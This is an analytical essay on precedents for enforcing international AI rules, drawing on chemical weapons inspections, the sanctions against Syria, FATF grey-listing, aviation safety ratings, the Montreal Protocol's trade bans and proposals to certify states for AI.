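The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all of its members. Unlike nuclear safeguards, it gives international inspectors the same rights in every member state, including the United States, Russia and China. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit private chemical plants, so the treaty is a useful precedent for inspecting private AI developers. Members can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but none had done so by July 2025. After the OPCW found that Syria had attacked its own people with sarin and chlorine, the other members suspended Syria's right to vote.

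### Routine inspections of private plants

Many chemicals with military uses are also ordinary industrial products. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The Convention lets companies make most of these chemicals, but their governments must declare which plants make them and roughly how much.

The treaty sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with hardly any peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. For other chemicals, inspection under the Verification Annex depends on the substance and the yearly quantity.

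| Chemicals | Example | Yearly quantity above which inspectors may visit | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 10 tonnes, or less for the most toxic | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies report to a national authority, which passes the information to the OPCW every year. The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 sites mainly by risk. It picks the others at random, weighted to spread inspections among countries and to account for what each plant could make. A company therefore cannot predict when it will be inspected.

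Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, sometimes by taking samples. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative, with inspectors checking a declaration rather than conducting an investigation. Routine visits can therefore expose misuse of a declared plant, but they are unlikely to find a secret one.

Inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites by June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. In the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, or about one for every twenty declared sites. The OPCW (2024) reports that it completed 98 per cent of its planned industry inspections in 2023, including all those at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites.

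Like most treaties, the Convention applies to companies through their governments. Article VII requires each member to apply the treaty's bans to everyone on its territory through criminal law. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 defines the types of inspection, gives inspectors a right of entry and makes it an offence to obstruct them. In the United States, if a company refuses a routine inspection, officials must get an administrative warrant from a judge.

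Chemical companies feared that inspectors would learn their recipes and production methods. During the treaty negotiations, governments and companies tested the proposed rules in practice inspections. Inspectors now sign secrecy agreements, and the OPCW can discipline anyone who leaks. An agreement with the host state can settle in advance which parts of a plant inspectors will see. Inspectors can also set their instruments to show only whether a sample contains listed chemicals.

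AI inspectors could use a similar technique. They might run an agreed test on a developer's model and see only whether it passed, not the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). But an AI developer's secrets are harder to separate from what inspectors need to know. A plastics company has no use for nerve gas, so chemical inspectors can look for nerve gas and ignore the company's recipes. To check a rule on training, AI inspectors might have to examine the methods and data that give a developer its lead over competitors. They would also need to arrive sooner, because a developer can change what its chips are doing much faster than a chemical company can convert a plant.

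### The rules for a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request an inspection of any facility or location in another member state, declared or not, to settle a question about possible non-compliance. The US government's Chemical Weapons Convention website reproduces the rules in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

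The requesting government applies to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council of 41 member states. The government must describe the suspected breach, provide "all appropriate information" on which its concern is based, and give the site's location as exactly as it can. It may propose an observer to accompany the inspectors, though the inspected state can refuse that person.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it may do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41. No country has a veto, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. As with snapback, enforcement goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, so a government with only a few loyal allies on the Council cannot protect itself.

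| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The director-general acknowledges the request | Within 1 hour |
| The inspected state receives notice | At least 12 hours before the team reaches its point of entry |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry |
| The team reaches the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of arrival, or 24 if the state has declared the facility |
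| The team gets inside | Within 108 hours of arrival |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the state agrees to an extension |
| The team submits a preliminary report | Within 72 hours of returning to its base |

The 108 hours allow for a dispute about the site's boundary. The state may propose a wider perimeter than the accuser requested, and the two sides can spend up to 72 hours negotiating at the site. Meanwhile, inspectors may photograph traffic, check departing vehicles and take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site. If the state uses all the time available, at least five days pass between notice and entry. Access is faster at a declared plant because the briefing at the gate may take no more than three hours.

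Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the inspected state over what they may see, under a procedure called managed access. The state must allow "the greatest degree of access" compatible with its constitutional rules on property and searches, and it may protect national security. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit sample analysis to listed chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a particular area. The state may not use these measures to hide a breach of the convention. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

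These rules would work badly at an AI data centre. A chemical weapons programme leaves residues and bulky equipment, and cameras at the gate may catch a lorry removing the equipment. An AI developer could copy a model out over the network and delete its records long before the five days ended. The treaty also lets a state log off its computers, which would hide most of what an AI inspector needs to see. AI inspectors would need the power to freeze records and monitor network traffic from the moment of notice. Managed access is still worth copying, because it lets a government protect a secret but requires it to answer the suspicion some other way.

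Inspectors cannot force their way in if a state defies the treaty. The inspectors' report describes how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council then decides whether a breach occurred and whether the accusing state abused the procedure.

### Why governments have not used it

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor did any member request an investigation of alleged use, a related procedure for suspected attacks. In the treaty's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection.

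Fear of retaliation is probably one reason states avoid requesting challenge inspections. An accused state can respond by demanding an inspection of its accuser's laboratories or military bases, and the countries with the best intelligence usually have many secret sites of their own. American law reflects this wariness by letting the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the Convention does not contain. If a company refuses a challenge inspection, American officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

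An accuser may also be wrong. In 1993, before the Convention took effect, the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials and American advisers searched its cargo in a Saudi port and found none, and China demanded an apology. Under the Convention, if the Council judges an inspection abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay for it. The embarrassment would probably matter more than the cost, and even a correct accuser might face it, because a guilty state has several days to remove the evidence.

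Requesting an inspection can also put intelligence sources at risk. The accusing state must explain its suspicion to a council of 41 governments, and the accused state receives the request before inspectors arrive. If the evidence came from a spy or an intercepted message, the details could reveal how the accuser obtained it. Inspections of AI developers would raise the same problem. Perhaps only a few employees would know about a forbidden training run, so a precise request could expose the one who reported it.

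Governments also have quieter ways to raise a concern. They can question another member directly, and it must answer within ten days. They can also put the question through the Executive Council, which may ask for a group of experts to examine the evidence. In October 2021, 45 countries formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within the deadline but denied responsibility and asked questions of its own, which left the matter unsettled.

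Members have also asked the OPCW for specially arranged missions. Its 2025 update lists work in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and says that members have preferred such missions to the formal procedures. In most of these places, the government wanted help investigating a chemical attack or a threat of one. Britain, for instance, invited OPCW experts after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. They confirmed which substance the attackers had used but had no mandate to inspect laboratories in Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack.

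The availability of these missions is the best-documented explanation, because the OPCW itself gives it, but it applies only when the host agrees to a visit. The missions are no substitute when a country suspects a hostile state of hiding a factory. In those cases, fear of retaliation, doubts about the evidence and the need to protect sources probably matter more. Some governments may also have complied because they feared an inspection.

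Because challenge inspections have long gone unused, many members have not made all the arrangements that a short-notice visit would need. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, 20 had given no usable information about visas, and 107 had supplied nothing about radio frequencies for inspection teams. The OPCW trains for challenge inspections and says it is ready, but none of its inspectors has ever carried one out, and most leave within seven years.

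### What happened after Syria broke the treaty

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, under threat of American air strikes. A sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed hundreds of people three weeks earlier. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. It also declared 27 production facilities, and the OPCW (2026) has verified that all of them have been destroyed.

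Members had little need for an ordinary challenge inspection in Syria, although a law article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), discussed the idea. In September 2013 the Executive Council had already authorised inspectors to visit any site that a member linked to Syria's programme, unless the director-general considered the visit unwarranted. Syria still did not make an honest declaration. In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the OPCW's Council blamed the former government for more than 11 years of obstruction.

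Chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the convention. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible for several of them, but its mandate ended in November 2017 after Russia vetoed extensions in the Security Council. Russia also voted against letting the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria, but it had no veto there, and the organisation's members approved the change by 82 to 24 in June 2018.

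The OPCW's new investigators reported in April 2020 on three attacks in March 2017 on the town of Lataminah. As Fadel Abdulghany, of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, they found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of the attacks and chlorine in the other, which was against the town's hospital. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the attacks, disclose any remaining chemical weapons and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

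The OPCW's full membership suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The OPCW had never before imposed this sanction on a member, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. It remained a member with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

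The penalty came four years after the attacks and was far too weak to outweigh what a government at war expected to gain from chemical weapons. The treaty also lets members recommend collective measures against an offender and take grave cases to the UN, but Russia was protecting Syria in the Security Council. The OPCW vote officially established that Syria had broken the treaty but did little to punish Bashar al-Assad's government, which still did not correct its declaration.

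Syria's cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government recognised the OPCW's investigations, and from March 2025 it let teams take samples, interview former weapons experts and collect documents. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. In June Syria amended its declaration to add what Foreign Minister Asaad Al-Shaibani described as one production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

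The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Qatar drafted the decision and 66 other members sponsored it, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Syria had not met the condition members set in 2021, which was to complete everything the Council had demanded in 2020. Abdulghany reports that 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open ten days before the decision.

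In November 2025, members had changed the rule to let the Council restore Syria's rights while "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent, as the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) records. The change was reasonable, because the officials who had hidden the weapons were gone and their successors were helping to find them. But it gave up some pressure before the work was complete, and the next suspended government may ask for the same leniency.

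Inspections in Syria are still going on. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November that a team had just found more equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons. Syria asked that month for a timetable for completing the inspections and ending the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

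Syria's cooperation followed a change of government that the OPCW's suspension of its voting rights did not cause. An AI inspectorate with the same powers could document a host state's breach even if a major power objected. But it would need a heavier penalty to influence a government that valued a forbidden model more than its vote in the organization.

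## Loss of market access as a penalty

A market-access penalty cuts a state or its companies off from trade, finance or customers. Governments, banks and buyers can apply one under national law, so it needs no force and often no Security Council vote. It can also hurt far more than losing a vote in an international organisation. Foreign banks are warier of customers whose country has weak controls on money laundering. The United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries with poor safety oversight, and members of the treaty protecting the ozone layer may not trade certain goods with non-members. Researchers proposed a similar system for AI in 2023. In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that access to markets should depend on accepting AI safety principles.

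### How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It has about 40 members, no founding treaty and no power to impose fines. Its standards still apply across more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026), because nine regional bodies also use them.

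*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, explains how the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews a country. A small team of legal, police and financial experts visits two or three times. It grades the country's laws against 40 recommendations, then grades how well the whole system works on 11 outcomes. The country can dispute the draft report before FATF members adopt it. Until the FATF introduced the second set of grades in 2012–13, it looked mainly at laws, so a government could get off the list by passing statutes that its officials did not apply.

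A country with many serious failings normally has a year to fix them. If it falls short, it agrees an action plan with the FATF and goes on the "grey list". A country that refuses to commit to a plan goes on the "black list", and one that makes too little progress can be moved there too. Members often extend the deadlines.

In February 2026, Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) named 22 grey-listed jurisdictions. *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, reports that in June the FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that on 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco and added no others. These changes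 leave 18 jurisdictions on the list.

| List | Jurisdictions after October 2026 | What the FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | To take the listing into account when judging risk |
| Black | Myanmar | Extra checks on business with the country |
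| Black | Iran, North Korea | Extra checks and countermeasures, which can include cutting financial ties |

The FATF also warned Myanmar and Vietnam that it would consider further steps if they had not made progress by February 2027.

### How banks turn a listing into a cost

The cost of grey-listing comes mostly from banks protecting themselves. Grey-listing does not oblige American banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to the listed country, as National Law Review points out. But a bank in Abidjan that wants to send dollars needs an account at a bank that can clear them, usually in the United States. If criminals move money through that account, the American bank may be held responsible. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls.

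After a listing, the American bank may ask for more documents, hold payments for longer or charge more. If the account earns less than the checks cost, the bank may close it, a practice known as de-risking. Investors may also use the list as a quick guide to risk and move their money elsewhere. The chance that a penalty takes effect (c in the deterrence condition) is fairly high, because thousands of banks and investors apply it for their own reasons and the FATF does not have to persuade each government to act.

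allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list on 25 October 2024. The government then strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information on who owns companies, and increased investigations and prosecutions for money laundering. On 19 June 2026 the FATF judged the country's reform plan substantially complete. It removed the country from the list on 30 October, after a visit to check that the reforms were working. The sequence suggests that the listing helped, though the government may have wanted some of the reforms anyway.

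The threat of a listing can have an effect before any listing happens. La Trobe University (2024) found that businesses and civil society groups in some countries had used the prospect of economic harm to press their governments to comply.

### What a listing costs

Kida and Paetzold estimated how far grey-listing reduces the foreign capital that enters a country. Their main sample covered 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been on the list at some point. In simplified form, their model was

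capital inflow = a × (listed or not) + other influences + a constant for each country + error

They measured each quarter's inflow as a share of GDP. The "listed" variable is 1 from three quarters before the FATF's announcement to three quarters after it, and 0 otherwise, so the coefficient *a* is the effect of listing.

Many things besides a listing affect capital flows, such as American interest rates, a country's credit rating and its growth. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidate variables, including combinations of the basic ones, and narrowed them using lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict a listing, then kept both sets in the final regression. This reduces the risk of blaming the list for a fall in inflows caused by something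 else, such as a credit downgrade.

When the FATF listed a country, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP (95 per cent confidence interval: 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). Estimated separately, direct investment fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, investment in shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and loans and other flows by 3.6 per cent.

The 7.6 per cent figure is a fall in gross inflows around the time of the listing, not a fall in GDP. Residents also sent less money abroad, which offset part of the loss, and inflows partly recovered over the following quarters. The estimated effect was 4.8 per cent with a window of one quarter on either side of the announcement, and 8.2 per cent with a window of four. Listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations, and the method can adjust only for measured influences. For example, a government that is becoming more corrupt might frighten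 investors and fail its FATF review at the same time.

Earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review mostly found smaller effects. One detected little systematic effect on bank flows to 38 tax havens, and another found that direct investment in Latin America and the Caribbean fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of GDP. A study of payment messages between banks found that 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments went to listed countries. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, points out that banks may react during the review, before the FATF announces anything, which makes all such effects harder to estimate. A listing probably imposes a real cost on many developing countries, but 7.6 per cent is a high estimate. It is also of little use for predicting the effect on the leading AI powers, since Kida and Paetzold left China out as a special case and the United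 States was not in their sample.

### Aviation safety ratings

Each state licenses its own airlines, pilots and aircraft under standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO audits the national regulators, not the airlines. It can publish a serious failing but cannot ground an aircraft, and other governments decide how to respond. In 2015, after an audit of Thailand went badly, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines.

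The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, placing countries that pass in Category 1 and those that fail in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes. The European Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans outright, and it can ban every airline that a particular state licenses. It did this to Indonesia in July 2007, let the first few airlines back in 2009 and lifted the last of the bans in June 2018. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), China similarly accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards.

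The FAA withdrew Mexico's Category 1 rating on 25 May 2021, after finding that the country's regulator fell short of ICAO standards in several areas. Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States, their most important foreign market, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Delta had to stop putting its code on Aeroméxico's flights. American airlines could still add services to Mexico. The FAA sent experts to help the Mexican regulator, and in spring 2023 Mexico's Congress amended the country's aviation laws. The FAA restored the rating on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade.

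The penalty worked partly because the United States lost little by imposing it, and its own airlines gained. The American government also paid for some of the help Mexico needed to regain its rating. But Mexico had already been downgraded once before, for only four months from July 2010, and its regulator had not stayed up to standard after that.

### Trade bans and aid under the Montreal Protocol

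The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters worried that factories would move to countries that stayed out. Article 4 therefore required members to stop importing the original group of controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members later also banned imports from non-members of certain products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members could exempt a non-member from the bans if they found that it was following the rules.

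South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, and accounts of the treaty often credit its trade rules for that decision. The treaty also offered poorer countries incentives to join. Developing countries that consumed little of the ozone-depleting chemicals got ten extra years to meet the targets. A Multilateral Fund, created in 1990 and financed by richer members, pays the additional costs of switching to substitutes and has approved more than $4 billion. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

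Members also combined restrictions with aid in dealing with a major power, Russia, which warned in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members limited Russia's CFC exports largely to former Soviet states, and Western governments helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. It is hard to say how much the trade bans contributed to the treaty's success, because substitutes became available, the main producing countries supported the phase-out, and no country stayed outside the treaty long enough to serve as a comparison.

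The drafters of the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the protocol's members decided that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell such goods from others. They would have the same difficulty with much of what AI helps to produce.

### Certifying states for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies, an approach they call jurisdictional certification. It would cover only civilian AI. A country would pass if it had adopted the agreed safety rules and could reliably enforce them. The organisation might judge enforcement by results, as the Financial Action Task Force does. National regulators would still license and inspect developers. This should make the scheme easier for the United States and China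 to accept, because foreign inspectors would have less chance to learn developers' secrets.

One possible standard would require a licence to develop or deploy any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations. Regulators would adjust this threshold over time. Before training, the developer would tell its regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside body would assess the risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model.

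Certified states would penalize an uncertified state by refusing to import goods whose supply chains include its AI. They could also refuse to sell it chips and other inputs. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so each member would write them into its own law and lose its certificate if it dropped them. As with snapback, the penalty would then apply by default, which raises v, the chance that governments impose it.

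Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme could weaken or collapse if a very large market left. Other members would have to choose between banning trade with it and losing their own certificates, and several might leave too. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme, which would make the choice of founders critical. If the United States joined, few countries would accept losing access to its market by staying out, but if it refused, the founders would have to begin by banning trade with the country that supplies much of their AI.

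The import ban would also be difficult to apply. Engineers in many countries use AI models to write software and design products, and the finished product often shows no trace of which model they used. A ban covering every such product would affect a large share of world trade and be nearly impossible to check. Restricting paid AI services and chip sales would be more practical, because those involve contracts, payments and a limited number of suppliers. These restrictions would not cover models that anyone can download. Regulators could forbid companies to offer services based on those models, but could do little about private use.

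Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that enforcement through trade works. The review found that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance treaties the main exception. It also found signs that enforcement provisions could help in other fields. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a treaty meant to increase trade differs from one that restricts trade to make AI safer. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) considers ICAO and its counterpart for shipping, and concludes that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions.

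Macron has a simpler proposal. According to dpa-AFX, he argued in a video message to a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency had announced the declaration without a timetable or penalties.

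Agreeing to principles is a much weaker condition for market access than certification. A developer could sign, change nothing and keep its access unless governments also agreed how to revoke access for signatories that broke the principles. The European Union could set up such a process for its own market, where it already has legal power to restrict AI models.

### Whether it would work against the leading AI states

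Côte d'Ivoire needed foreign banks more than they needed it, and Mexico's airlines depended on American airports. In AI, countries that might threaten to close their markets mostly depend on the companies they would be threatening, because American companies lead in cloud computing, chip design and advanced AI research, as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports.

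| System | Who applies the penalty | What the target loses | Cost to those applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF lists | Banks and investors | Capital and cheap payments | Low |
| Aviation ratings | Importing states | New routes, or all flights | Low, and their own airlines may gain |
| Montreal Protocol | All members | Trade in listed chemicals and products | Low once substitutes existed |
| AI certification, against a small state | All members | Chips and customers | Low |
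| AI certification, against the United States | All other members | Foreign customers | High |

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could itself cut off access to advanced AI models. The Trump administration, citing national security, ordered the AI developer Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, and the company took them offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Such a scheme could enforce safety standards in the partner countries if the United States made good regulation a condition of access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had raised the possibility of limiting access to powerful AI in places that govern it badly. But the supplier would set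 the terms of such a scheme, and no one would enforce them against the supplier.

The global minimum tax shows how a large state can defeat a rule of this kind. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits. If a company's home country taxed it less, other countries where it operated could collect the difference, so the rule could in principle apply to American companies without American consent. According to an article in IPS Journal, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal as soon as he returned to office in 2025. Republicans in Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rule. By the end of June 2025 the other G7 governments had agreed to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

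The reply to this objection is that developers still need foreign customers. Macron told reporters at the G7 summit that it was in Washington's interest to widen access, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. He also promised more money for France's own AI industry. Cutting off supply may therefore cost American developers sales for years, because buyers would pay for alternatives to protect themselves.

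Losing a market could also reduce a developer's profits by a larger percentage than its sales, because it spends much of its money on training models before it sells anything. For example, a hypothetical developer with revenue of 100 and costs of 80 makes a profit of 20. If it lost foreign sales worth 30 and saved only 10 in running costs, its revenue and costs would both be 70, leaving no profit. Such a developer would have a strong reason to accept foreign safety rules and to lobby its own government to do the same.

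Importing states have already forced changes on a leading American exporter. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union followed the next day. The FAA still considered it safe at that point, but grounded it on 13 March. Boeing redesigned the flight-control software, and European regulators did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. Common estimates put Boeing's direct costs at about $20 billion. The governments were restricting one product after two similar accidents, and airlines could fly other aircraft. A coalition could probably restrict a particular AI model in the same way after a serious incident, if a tolerable substitute existed.

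Other countries also control parts of the chip supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. In theory the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could withhold chips from a state that refused safety rules. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, and both companies rely on American technology that Washington can restrict, so this threat would be more credible against China than against the United States.

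Even heavy losses for its developers might not deter a host state that expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive lead, since the state could cover those losses with subsidies. Cutting off market access therefore looks most useful for stopping risky projects from moving to smaller countries, and for influencing developers whose government does not much care whether they comply.

### Unequal treatment and trade law

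Smaller countries have long complained that the FATF judges them by rules they did not write. Nine of the fifteen jurisdictions on its first list in June 2000 were small islands, going by the dates Kida and Paetzold give. Poor countries still find the standards hard to meet. The FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received the lowest grade, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. FATF members agreed that month to introduce tailored assessments for such countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

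The FATF has listed its own members, including Greece, Argentina and Turkey in the years after 2010. The United States has never been on either list. The FATF's 2016 review of the country gave it the lowest grade on four of the 40 recommendations, including the one on finding out who owns companies. That was too few failings to trigger a listing, so the country's absence from the lists doesn't prove favouritism. In October 2026 the FATF adopted a new review of the United States, which it planned to publish in December. Russia's absence is harder to explain. The FATF suspended its membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stood in February 2026, according to FIAU's *FATF Public Statements* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial intelligence agency. But the FATF has not put Russia on either list, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to.

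An AI certifier would face similar complaints, particularly if the states with the most dangerous models wrote the rules. Trager and colleagues propose that the certifier give countries without frontier developers seats on its board and offer to monitor companies for governments that lack the staff. Experience with the Montreal Protocol suggests that funding matters as much as board seats. A country that receives help to meet a standard has less reason to see the standard as a way of keeping it out of the market.

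World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid import bans and require members to treat similar goods from all other members alike. Exceptions allow measures to protect human life or essential security. For services, which include most AI sold online, a country's duties depend partly on which sectors it has agreed to open.

A trade dispute over shrimp closely resembles the AI proposal. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could serve a legitimate purpose, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. American officials had in effect insisted on their own methods, and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. They had also kept out shrimp caught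 with turtle-safe nets if the country where it was caught was not certified. The United States then accepted programmes that were comparably effective and offered to negotiate with the complainants, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in October 2001.

An AI scheme that followed that ruling would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. It would let countries reach the required level of safety in their own way, invite all of them to negotiate, and give any state it refused reasons and a chance to appeal. It would also need a way to admit careful developers from uncertified states, so certifying only states would not be enough. But retaliation might matter more than a legal defeat. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave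 it unresolved. A state that objected to losing market access would be more likely to respond with tariffs or export bans than with a legal challenge.

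## What rarely used powers reveal about political will

The African Union (AU) has never sent troops under Article 4(h), and by July 2025 no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection. Disuse alone does not prove a lack of political will, but there is enough other evidence to judge the AU's will to use Article 4(h). Since 2002, UN and AU inquiries have found evidence of the crimes listed in Article 4(h) in at least eleven situations, and the AU has not intervened against a government's wishes in any of them.

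### Four explanations for an unused power

A power may go unused because its trigger has never occurred, because the threat of using it is enough to deter violations, because an easier tool achieves the same result, or because governments are unwilling to accept the consequences of using it. These explanations lead to different predictions.

The easiest explanation to test is that a power has gone unused because the conditions for using it never arose. If so, investigators independent of the governments holding the power should find no case that meets those conditions, provided they have looked. The lack of challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many members have hidden a weapons factory. Mass killings are harder to hide, so the explanation is easier to test for powers meant to stop them.

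If the threat of using a power deters violations, they should become rarer after governments create the power. A government close to triggering the power should also pull back when threatened, as may have happened in Burundi in December 2015. But deterrence cannot explain why governments don't use the power after a violation, because by then the threat has already failed.

If a power is rarely used because a less drastic measure is enough, we should find that the responsible body used that measure and that the violation stopped soon afterwards. Years of mediation while the killing continues would be evidence against this explanation.

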